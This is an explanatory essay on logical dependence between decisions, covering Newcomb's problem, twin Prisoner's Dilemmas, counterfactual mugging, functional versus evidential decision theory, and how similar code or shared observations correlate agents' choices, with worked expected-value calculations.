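# Logical dependence between decisions: its sources and how to track it

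## What does it mean for one decision to depend logically on another?

Two facts that follow from fixed definitions or programs are logically dependent when settling one settles the other, or changes what a reasoner should expect of it. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, the standard approach is to weigh what an action would cause. But a decision may be the output of a fixed procedure. Other facts can then depend on the decision even though it does not cause them, such as what an identical procedure returns elsewhere, or what a good predictor of the procedure wrote down yesterday. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Robert Nozick published the best-known one, Newcomb's problem, in 1969.

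### Two machines and one digit

Suppose that two machines in separate buildings each compute the trillionth digit of pi and print "even" or "odd". Neither machine affects the other, so smashing the first would not change what the second prints. Yet an observer who reads "odd" on the first machine knows that the second also prints "odd", barring a malfunction.

The observer's probabilities reflect this link. Let A be the statement that the first machine prints "even" and B the statement that the second does. Before looking, a sensible observer gives each a probability of 1/2. Both machines compute the same digit, so P(A and B) is also 1/2. If A and B were independent, it would be P(A)P(B) = 1/4.

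*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) gives a more elaborate example of the same point. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers of the Song dynasty, whose civilizations have had no contact for thousands of years, each build a calculator and use it to multiply 758439 by 990452. A causal diagram has no arrow between the two outputs, so a reasoner who relies on it and sees that the third digit of the product is odd on the Chinese calculator still assigns a probability of 1/2 to that digit being even on the Mayan one, when the probability should be close to zero.

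In both logical dependence and ordinary statistical correlation, one event can be evidence about another that it does not cause, but the two work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence for heads on the second. Once someone learns the bias, the first toss is no longer evidence about the second, so the bias is said to "screen off" one toss from the other. Altair applies the same reasoning to the calculators. An observer could inspect both machines and confirm that they multiply correctly. This would account for any correlation that the machines' physical similarity or common history could explain, so the causal diagram would treat their outputs as independent. But the outputs would remain correlated for the observer until they learned the product, which is the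 only thing that screens one output off from the other.

Causal dependence is narrower than logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. Her note depends causally on the calculator, because a different display would have produced a different note. A second calculator, working on the same sum on the far side of the universe, has no causal connection to the first, but its answer must still match. If both calculators are also pink, the match in color is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the other's color.

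### Dependence for whom?

The product in Altair's example is 751,197,424,428, so its third digit from the left is a 1. A reader who has checked the multiplication and trusts the machines now assigns probability 1 to each machine outputting "odd". The probability that both output "odd" is also 1, which equals 1 × 1, so by the usual test the two outputs are now independent. This reader learns nothing about one output by looking at the other.

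The machines still compute the same function, whatever an observer knows, but that fact is no longer useful for inference. Although both statements were already true or false before anyone built a calculator, P(A and B) can differ from P(A)P(B) as long as a reasoner does not know whether they are true. An agent that is still deliberating is in the same position about its own choice, because it has not yet worked out what its procedure will return.

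This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. For example, the definition of pi fixes its trillionth digit, but someone who accepts the definition may still not know that digit. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm for managing logical uncertainty, and gives mathematical conjectures and long-running computer programs as typical things to be uncertain about.

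Standard probability theory has no proper place for uncertainty about logical facts. A coherent probability distribution gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so assigning 1/2 to a claim about a digit of pi is already incoherent. *Logical Induction* traces the observation that coherence requires logical omniscience back at least to Good in 1950. According to *Embedded Agency*, a theorist has to choose between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one. For a single digit the inconsistency does little harm, and the examples below use such probabilities. In harder cases it is less clear what the probabilities should be.

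### Agents, policies and updateless choice

We can carry the idea over from calculators to decisions by describing an agent as a program, as Wei Dai (2009) does in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The agent has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The decision is the choice of Y. "S returns Y on input X" is then the same type of statement as "the trillionth digit of pi is odd". The program and the input determine the answer, and the agent finds it out by running.

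An observation is information that reaches the agent from outside, and an action is an output that the agent sends back. The agent's state of knowledge is everything it has observed and worked out by the time it decides. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. For example, an agent that will see either heads or tails, and can then either pay or refuse, has four possible policies: always pay, never pay, pay only on heads, and pay only on tails.

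One decision depends logically on another when their outputs are related in the same way as the two printouts. The outputs can come from two agents, or from one agent in two different states of knowledge. They don't have to be equal. For example, Dai mentions a program that always returns the first bit of whatever S returns, so determining S's output also determines that program's output.

In most theories of choice, an agent observes something, updates its probabilities, and then takes the action that looks best given those probabilities. An updateless agent instead ranks whole policies by their expected value before observing anything, then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what it actually observes.

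The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* uses a small game to show why it matters whether an agent ranks policies or single actions. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and he pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that evaluates one action at a time, even by its original probabilities, may reason that its counterpart will probably say $10, and so say $10 itself. An agent that evaluates policies compares "$20 either way" (worth $20) with "$10 either way" (worth $10) and the mixed policies (worth nothing), and takes the $20. Dai's first version of the theory had this flaw, and he fixed it in 2010 by having the agent choose policies.

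### Two readings of "depends"

Even if a distant fact and a decision are correlated, we still need to say when the agent should treat the fact as depending on the decision. Decision theorists who take logical dependence seriously have given two answers.

On the evidential reading, a distant fact F depends on an act if P(F | act) differs from P(F), that is, if learning of the act would change how likely one thinks F is. This relation is symmetric, so if the act is evidence about a prediction, the prediction is also evidence about the act.

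On the logical-causal reading, dependence has a direction. The agent imagines its decision procedure returning a different output, lets everything downstream of that output change, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this view, and say that a system's behaviour "subjunctively depends" on the function the system computes.

The choice of reading often makes no difference. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, for illustration, that studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 90%. Studying is good evidence of a pass, and the pass is also downstream of the decision to study. The choice of reading also makes no difference if we replace the two calculators with two copies of one agent. Each copy's choice is evidence about the other's, and both choices are downstream of the procedure they share.

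The readings give different answers when a decision and an outcome share a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, the evidential calculation would give $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, so the agent would abstain. On the logical-causal reading, the cancer does not depend on the decision, so its probability is the same either way. The agent smokes because smoking adds $1,000.

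Abstaining looks like a mistake, and many philosophers have rejected evidential reasoning because of such cases. Ellery Eells gave a reason to doubt this verdict. He argued that an agent who reflects on her own evidence, including her taste for smoking, already has the information that smoking would give her, so even an evidential reasoner can smoke. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out a further difficulty for evidential reasoning. If a deterministic agent is described accurately enough, every action it will not take has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on such an action are undefined.

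The logical-causal reading has its own weakness, which is that it requires reasoning about impossibilities. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, so it could not have returned "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their theory. They consider the difficulty technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. That argument seems too quick, since a mathematician who explores a false conjecture is trying to find the contradiction, whereas the agent needs to avoid reaching it and still get a definite answer. According to the wiki entry, which quotes Soares speaking from memory, Dai hoped instead that conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution would be enough.

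### Four standard problems

Much of the argument about logical dependence turns on four problems.

In **Newcomb's problem**, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the agent's choice counts as settling what she predicted, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. On this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

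Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the money is already there or it is not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. They answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry explains, they can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, while denying that taking one box is rational when the time comes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, although almost everyone who reasons that way gets only $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by the difference it makes in the circumstances as they stand or by how well agents who choose that way tend to fare.

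The **twin Prisoner's Dilemma** puts two copies of one agent in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives 3 to each and mutual defection gives 1 to each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If the other copy's move is held fixed, defection always gives a higher payoff (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). But the copies cannot move differently, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein add that the match need not be perfect. Against an opponent who makes the same move 90% of the time, the expected payoff with these numbers is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperation and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defection. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as the rate of agreement is above 5/7, or about 71%.

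In **counterfactual mugging**, which a comment under Dai's post credits to Vladimir Nesov, the agent learns the result of a coin flip before deciding. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. Paying now costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return. Before the flip, however, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while that of a policy of refusing is $0.

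An updateless agent therefore pays. In the standard set-up, an agent that updates on heads refuses, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. The two kinds of reasoner differ in when they will commit to paying. In the wiki entry's version, Omega scans the agent at some moment in order to simulate it. A causal reasoner will commit if asked before the scan, because the simulation is still in the future, but will refuse afterwards, even while the coin is hidden. An evidential reasoner will commit at any time until it sees the coin. A commenter under Dai's post observed that an unknown binary digit of pi could replace the coin, in which case the branch where Omega pays out was never possible.

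**Parfit's hitchhiker** has the same structure with higher stakes. An agent is stranded in the desert and will probably die without help, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift into town in return for $1,000, payable on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will keep it. Once in town, the agent gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential reasoners both refuse. The driver usually predicts this and leaves them in the desert. If she is equally accurate about agents who would pay and agents who would refuse, the expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of refusing.

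Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma require only the idea that a decision can bear on something it does not cause. In the mugging and hitchhiker cases, the agent has also observed something (how the coin landed, or that it has reached town) that makes the favourable side of the bargain seem irrelevant. Whether the agent pays depends on whether it uses that observation in its calculation.

### The question of 2009

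Dai's post drew a long discussion, much of it about whether two programs written by strangers would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Some participants supposed that the programs' decisions would be independent unless each could inspect the other's code. One participant objected that decisions can be logically dependent without anyone studying source code. Someone who predicts that almost any clever player will defect is already guessing what many separate procedures return, and that their outputs are correlated.

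If dependence can be that loose, it is harder to say where it begins and ends. In the same discussion, one commenter had sketched a "state network", a map of the states an agent could reach through different observations and actions. When a reader asked what had prompted the idea, the commenter raised the more general question of what gives rise to logical dependence, and how an agent could keep a record of it that is precise enough to use. The commenter's short answer was that, apart from a common algorithm, dependence comes from actions and observations. In this view, every state that follows an observation depends on that observation, and the states that precede an action depend on that action. Several actions can depend on a single observation, and those actions then depend on one another.

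## How does shared or similar code make decisions dependent?

Decisions can depend on each other because they come from a common algorithm. The simplest case is a pair of exact copies. Suppose two machines run the same deterministic program S on the same input X. "The first machine returns *cooperate*" and "the second machine returns *cooperate*" are true or false together, because each holds exactly when S returns *cooperate* on X. John Leslie described this effect in the journal *Mind* in 1991, as a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* pointed out in a comment. In Leslie's example, someone who has a perfect clone and kills a bird with a stone ensures that the clone kills a bird too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

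The copies need the same input as well as the same program. If one copy is in a red room and the other in a green one, S could cooperate on red and defect on green. The same problem arises in games where the players have different roles. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a forum post about Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), mentions a possible remedy. Before taking its role into account, each copy can choose a policy such as "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". Both copies face the same choice of policy, so they choose the same one.

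Yudkowsky and Soares say that a fault, such as a cosmic ray striking a calculator's circuitry, weakens the link between two computations without removing it. Take the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Suppose that each copy, independently, does the opposite of what S returns 5% of the time. If S returns "cooperate", a copy can expect 0.9025 × 3 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0025 × 1, or about 2.95. If S returns "defect", it can expect 0.9025 × 1 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0025 × 3, or about 1.15. S's output still affects both players' choices, and the expected payoffs stay close to the 3 and 1 they would get without faults.

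### Different programs that compute the same function

Two programs can give the same answers without sharing a line of code. For example, one program might play the Prisoner's Dilemma by calculating expected payoffs, while another looks up its move in a table that a programmer filled in by running the first program on every possible input. The second program doesn't calculate payoffs, but it returns the same move as the first on every input.

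Yudkowsky and Soares cover such cases by saying that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so the definition applies however the code is written and whatever hardware runs it. They speak of a function for ease of exposition, and could also have said that the two decision-makers depend on each other. They take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects.

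The word "subjunctively" is needed because matching outputs do not establish dependence. Consider a third program that consists of the single instruction "cooperate". If the expected-payoff program also cooperates, all three programs return the same move. If the expected-payoff program had instead returned "defect", the lookup table would also contain "defect", but the one-line program would still cooperate. So the table's move depends on the function, unlike the one-line program's, but an observer who saw only the three moves could not detect this difference.

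An agent that follows functional decision theory applies this test to its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how the theory differs from causal decision theory using the philosophical distinction between a type, which is a general kind of thing, and its tokens, which are particular instances. A causal decision theorist supposes that only one token, the act she is about to perform, were different, while a functional decision theorist supposes that the type were different, so that every system computing her decision function returned the new output. Functional decision theory assumes that the agent knows what depends on that output, but recognizing one's own function in an unfamiliar program is itself a hard problem.

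Yudkowsky and Soares reject a seemingly simpler variant, in which the agent supposes that it used a different function, although this is at least possible. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modeled the agent's actual function, so the prediction doesn't change if the agent only imagines running another one. For the prediction to change, the agent must imagine that everyone who modeled its actual function got the other function's answer, which brings back the impossible supposition.

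Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition involves nothing impossible, since some possible agents do choose A. The proposal works well where a predictor is responding to the agent's dispositions. The agent can infer less about a twin from it, because the agent also needs the premise that the twin is the same kind of agent. The shared function supplied that premise.

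### How far does a shared function reach?

A function has a value for every input, and anyone can compute it. Schwarz draws two difficulties from this, one of which concerns other inputs. Suppose that the theory actually recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say whether an agent who imagines the theory recommending A instead in the first problem may still assume that it recommends B′ in the second. If she may not, she could end up choosing an act because of the advantages of choosing some other act in some other situation.

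The other difficulty concerns other users of the function. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that she would never have been born. Suppose, for illustration, that she values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 90 and never existing at 0, and that a recommendation against children would have given her a 50% chance of existing. The recommendation to have children is then worth 90 and the recommendation against is worth 50, so she has children and is miserable, although she already exists and nothing she does now can change that.

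One reader replied that the case is incoherent. If each generation's choice is certain to match the last, then the grandfather and every earlier ancestor faced the same problem, and the chain of reasoning never reaches a first choice. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the match to be certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of the theory do better in his version.

His answer deals with the regress, but the agent in this case does two separate things. She treats her father's choice as depending on her own decision function, and she declines to use the fact that she exists. If she did only the first, she would hold her existence fixed and remain childless. The strange advice therefore counts against evaluating the link between the two decisions while ignoring something she has observed, not against the claim that shared code links them.

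### Is there a fact about which algorithm a machine runs?

The definition of subjunctive dependence assumes that two physical systems either do or do not compute the same function. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), denies that there is a fact about whether they do. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of a number where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. For the input 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

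If the minus sign means in that country what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and outputs the negative of the sum, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there instead write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets the displays. Applied to Newcomb's problem, this means that the agent should take one box on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two boxes on another, and that no fact determines which interpretation is correct.

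MacAskill expects defenders to turn to philosophical work on physical computation, but he doubts that it will help them. On most accounts, a process performs a computation if its physical states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Many such mappings usually exist, so one process performs many computations at once. Suppose some process underlying the US economy happened to map onto the agent's decision procedure. When she imagined her procedure returning something else, she would also have to imagine a different economy, which would change her estimate of what each box was worth.

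The most direct reply to the calculators came from a reader, who said they are plainly isomorphic because a fixed rule translates each one's display into the other's. If an agent's simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent says "two-box", the agent can compare "one box here and *une boîte* there" with "two boxes here and *deux boîtes* there" without deciding whether the algorithms are the same. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, which would matter if the payoffs depended on them, but in Newcomb's problem they don't.

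This reply seems right about the calculators. An observer who sees 7336 on one can predict −7336 on the other, however the minus sign is interpreted. Logical dependence in the broad sense does not require equal outputs, as Dai's first-bit program illustrates. MacAskill's example shows that "computes the same function" is too narrow a definition, which is a smaller problem than if there were no fact about whether the outputs are dependent.

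The economy is a harder case, because once we allow translation we need to say which translations count. On the evidential reading, if someone can map the economy onto the agent's procedure only by first working out what the procedure returns, then nobody learns anything about that output by observing the economy, and the supposed dependence disappears. The minus-sign rule still counts, because one can state it before either calculator has produced an answer. On the logical-causal reading, dependence is supposed to be more than evidence, so its defenders need a separate restriction on mappings. Another commenter, who defends the theory, accepted that a successful account must exclude the economy and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

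The same commenter also replied that we need facts about which computations occur regardless of this theory, since anyone who thinks that suffering depends on what a brain computes, and not on what it is made of, already relies on them. This means that other views share the problem, but it doesn't solve it, and a critic who rejects the computational view of mind can ignore the reply. The commenter also pointed to toy versions of the theory in which everything is well defined, including one that uses the logic of provability to define which of a deterministic agent's actions count as possible. These models define programs as mathematical objects, so the question of what a physical process computes does not arise.

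Schwarz's main objection would remain even if everyone agreed about which machine ran which algorithm. He objects that functional decision theory has agents suppose something impossible, namely that a function returned a different output. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, including contradictions. If a functional decision theorist did the same, she would conclude that if the theory recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

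A more restrained form of supposition creates a different problem, because the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing the false output. That arithmetic may entail that the output is false, in which case her revised degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also treats the lack of an account of impossible suppositions as a central challenge for the theory.

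### Agents that only approximate each other

Two agents rarely compute exactly the same function. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), say that an agent should cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, because the twin's output would change along with hers. They concede that this requires a notion of similarity between different algorithms, and that nobody has a full theory of such similarity.

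*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* challenges the claim about approximations. It treats a decision theory as a very large table that assigns an action to every situation. Real agents cannot compute the whole table for an ideal theory, so they estimate it. They may sample possible outcomes instead of adding them all up, or use rules of thumb for problems that are too hard to solve. Two agents with different resources will do this differently and end up with different tables. Each table corresponds to its own logical statement, so the two approximations are separate nodes in a dependency diagram. Both nodes depend on the ideal theory, but not on each other.

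An agent on the logical-causal reading asks what would change if its own approximation returned a different move. The other agent's move would not change, because it comes from another node. Defection gives a better outcome whatever the other agent does, so the agent defects. An agent on the evidential reading asks what its own move indicates. If its approximation returns "cooperate", the ideal theory probably recommends cooperation, so the other approximation probably returns "cooperate" too. This agent cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough.

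A numerical example illustrates the evidential argument. Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either move, and that each approximation independently follows the ideal 90% of the time. The two approximations then match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected payoff is 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 for cooperating and 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.72 for defecting.

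The result changes if the agent already knows what the ideal theory recommends, because the post assumes that the two approximations are independent given that recommendation. Suppose the ideal theory recommends cooperating. The other agent then cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever this agent does, so defecting has an expected value of 4.6 and cooperating only 2.7. In the terms used earlier, knowing the ideal recommendation screens off one approximation from the other. The post acknowledges that its evidential argument holds only without screening off. This restricts the argument considerably, since an agent may well be able to work out what the ideal theory recommends in a game as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

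The faulty copies at the start of this section also deviated from a common function, yet on the logical-causal reading they had reason to cooperate. The two cases differ in what each agent regards as its decision. The faulty copies choose the output of S, and errors occur afterwards. In the post, the errors are part of the agent's decision procedure, so its choice comes after the two paths have separated. Much of the disagreement about approximate copies is about whether to count such errors as part of the decision procedure.

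The post's author considers several ways to restore cooperation on the logical-causal reading:

- **The agents might happen to use the same approximation.** The author replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference breaks the link, so the probability of an exact match is too small to matter.
- **Both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems.** They could then share a node for those problems even if they differ elsewhere. The author replies that they would have to divide easy problems from hard ones in exactly the same way, which is unlikely if one has more computing power.
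- **There might be an obvious, standard way to approximate.** It would have to be implausibly precise, and the agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to follow it. A standard method would also make the agents' moves more strongly correlated, which helps evidential reasoners too.
- **Each agent might act as if it were choosing for the ideal theory.** Both approximations would then be downstream of its choice. But an agent that reasons in this way expects the other to cooperate on the same grounds, and sees an opportunity to exploit it. Both defect.

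The reply about easy problems is the least convincing. It works if the agents must share a large section of the table, because a difference in one entry then makes the whole section a different statement. But an agent facing a Prisoner's Dilemma needs only the entry for that situation. The author objects to dividing the table into single entries because a continuous range of situations may have no obvious division, and because agents do not see their situation in full detail. These objections may well hold for messy real cases, but they are less persuasive for a simple game that both players understand.

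A reader's comment under the post objects more generally that the author takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. The commenter argues that we add such nodes to a model because they help predict what happens when we decide, and that different agents may reasonably draw them differently. An agent could then give two close approximations a shared node. But if agents may draw a shared node wherever two outputs tend to match, it becomes unclear how the logical-causal reading differs from the evidential one.

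The author does not claim that the evidential approach always produces cooperation. Agents that approximate it badly may overlook the correlation between them, and agents that developed from slightly different principles may not be strongly correlated. The author also does not think that any neutral measure of success favors one reading. The conclusion applies to people who already want their decision theory to cooperate with similar opponents, and a committed causal decision theorist can accept the whole argument and still defect.

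### How similar is similar enough?

Two simple ways of measuring similarity give different thresholds for cooperation. The first uses the probability q that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defection has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better when q > 5/7, the threshold mentioned earlier.

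The second allows for exact copies only. With probability p the other player runs the agent's own algorithm and makes the same move. Otherwise it has nothing to do with the agent and cooperates with some fixed probability r. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 3p + 3r(1 − p)
- defect: p + (1 + 4r)(1 − p)

Subtracting one from the other shows that cooperation is better when 2p > (1 + r)(1 − p), or p > (1 + r)/(3 + r). The threshold is 1/3 if an unrelated opponent always defects (r = 0), 3/7 if r = 1/2, and 1/2 if an unrelated opponent always cooperates (r = 1). It rises with r because the agent gains more by defecting when an unrelated opponent is more likely to cooperate.

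The two thresholds agree when r = 1/2. An unrelated opponent then matches the agent half the time, whichever move the agent makes, so the probability of a match is q = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, and p = 3/7 gives q = 5/7. For any other value of r, the probability of a match depends on the agent's move, so no single q can describe the opponent. If p = 0.4 and r = 0.9, for example, the opponent matches a cooperator 94% of the time but a defector only 46% of the time. Defection is then worth 3.16 and cooperation only 2.82, though someone who knew only the 94% figure might conclude that cooperation was better.

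The calculation based on q doesn't account for why the players match. A defender of the logical-causal reading will accept it only if the match comes from a shared function, since a match from a common upbringing would be like the smoking lesion. The calculation based on p avoids this problem by counting only exact copies, but it gives no weight to near-copies, which are the common case. Neither calculation provides a way for an agent to estimate the probability it uses.

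The payoffs also matter. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a twin dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. The threshold for q is then 50.05%. Defecting gains $1,000 against an unrelated opponent, whatever that opponent does, while cooperating gains $999,000 against an exact copy. Cooperation is therefore better when p exceeds 0.001, regardless of r. This weakens the claim that the chance of running the same approximation is always too small to matter. That chance would have to be at least one in three with the smaller payoffs, but one in a thousand is enough with these, so the claim needs an argument that the chance is lower than that.

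Probabilities also help with MacAskill's objection about borderline cases. He imagines a physical process that influences both an agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box. The process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor modeling the agent. At some point, functional decision theory must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference. Commenters replied that good decisions often switch abruptly, as when the price of a hotel room slowly rises past the point where a traveler should book elsewhere.

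The hotel comparison works if the dependence itself varies by degrees. Near the traveler's switching point the two hotels are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one makes little difference. Likewise, if an agent's p declines gradually, cooperation and defection are almost equally good near the threshold. But if an agent is certain about the other player's program and recognizes only exact matches, a change to one relevant line of that program could take p from 1 to 0 at once. The advantage of cooperation over defection would then fall from 2 to somewhere between −1 and −2. Here the values themselves jump, and the hotel example doesn't make that more plausible.

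### When both players know that they are similar

So far r has been a fixed number, but an unrelated opponent may be making the same calculation. If p is above 1/2, cooperation is better whatever unrelated opponents do, so everyone who reasons this way cooperates. If p is below 1/3, everyone defects. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2 and the players do not randomize, neither arrangement is stable, because defection is better when unrelated opponents all cooperate and cooperation is better when they all defect.

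Game theorists and psychologists have studied cooperation based on similarity without assuming that the players run the same program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) draws on work in both fields, including a 2009 paper by the psychologist Ilan Fischer that treats how similar a player expects an opponent to be as a determinant of cooperation. This approach requires less than reading the other player's source code, but reading source code can support cooperation between programs that have little in common.

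A more recent paper, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation* (2026), applies the idea to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. It uses the models' behavior and written reasoning to develop a theory of decisions based on similarity. The theory covers symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Whether it is stable for all of them to use the same strategy depends on a similarity score b. When b is 0, the stable outcomes are the symmetric Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

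As b increases, cooperation becomes easier to sustain. In some of the paper's games, a score above 1/2 is enough to make full cooperation the only equilibrium, and in others the score must exceed 2/3. The scores can differ between pairs of players. Under suitable conditions, the best strategy for everyone to share is still the only equilibrium if all the scores are close enough to 1.

A similarity score of exactly 1 is hard to achieve even for software. Two AI agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. The paper therefore also covers near-copies by proving that, as the similarity score approaches 1, the players' combined payoff at equilibrium approaches the highest they could get by all using the same strategy. But the theorem takes the score as given, and two programs with nearly identical code can still differ in the line that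 determines whether they cooperate.

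## How do observations make decisions dependent?

Two agents whose code has nothing in common can still make dependent decisions if both have observed the same thing. If a commuter and a farmer hear the same forecast of rain, someone who sees the commuter leave home with an umbrella can guess that the farmer has put off the harvest. In the 2009 comment's terms, the states of knowledge that follow an observation all depend on it, and the actions taken in those states can depend on it too. Different agents may take those actions, or one agent may take them at different times.

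The comment also states the claim logically, treating observations as variables in a general program. Let P and Q be the programs of two agents, and let o be an observation that both will make. Before anyone knows o, their actions are P(o) and Q(o), which contain the same unknown. If o turns out to be 1, the agents run the more specific programs P(1) and Q(1). This extends the description of an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to several agents whose inputs overlap.

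The claim holds by definition for states of knowledge, but not always for actions. If P returns the same action whether o is 0 or 1, that action does not depend on o, even though the agent remembers seeing o.

### A public bit

Suppose that a screen shows a fair random bit s, which is 0 or 1, to two agents with unrelated programs. Each agent plays the number on the screen with probability 0.9 and the other number with probability 0.1, and given s the two choices are independent. The probabilities of the four outcomes are:

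| Outcome | s unknown | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Only the first plays 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only the second plays 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both play 0 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who cannot see the screen expects the agents' actions to match with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 if the actions were independent. If this person sees the first agent play 1, their probability that the second plays 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The mutual information between the actions, the average amount an observer learns about one from seeing the other, is about 0.32 bits. It would be 1 bit if the actions always matched.

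Someone who knows that s = 1 assigns probability 0.9 to the second agent playing 1, whatever the first agent does. The probability that both play 1 is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so s screens off one action from the other. Both agents can see the screen, so neither learns anything about the other's action from its own. Their actions are dependent only for a bystander who can't see the screen, or for the agents before it lights up.

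The common observation can lie far in the past. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a game with three players, two of whom went to business school, perhaps the same one. The third player doesn't know what business schools teach, so she thinks the other two will probably act alike but has no idea what they will do. Aumann points out that this requires no collusion, and that the two may be acting entirely independently.

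### Is this only a common cause?

A critic might object that none of this is logical dependence, because the bit s on the screen causes both actions. A causal diagram with an arrow from s to each agent would then account for the whole correlation.

If the bit comes from a coin toss, the objection is correct. No definition or program determines the result of a toss, and the actions are correlated in the same way as any two effects of one cause. But if s is 1 when the trillionth digit of pi is odd and 0 when it is even, and each agent computes the digit for itself, then the definition of pi fixes s and the link between the agents is logical. The table above is the same for an observer who does not know the digit, so the probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

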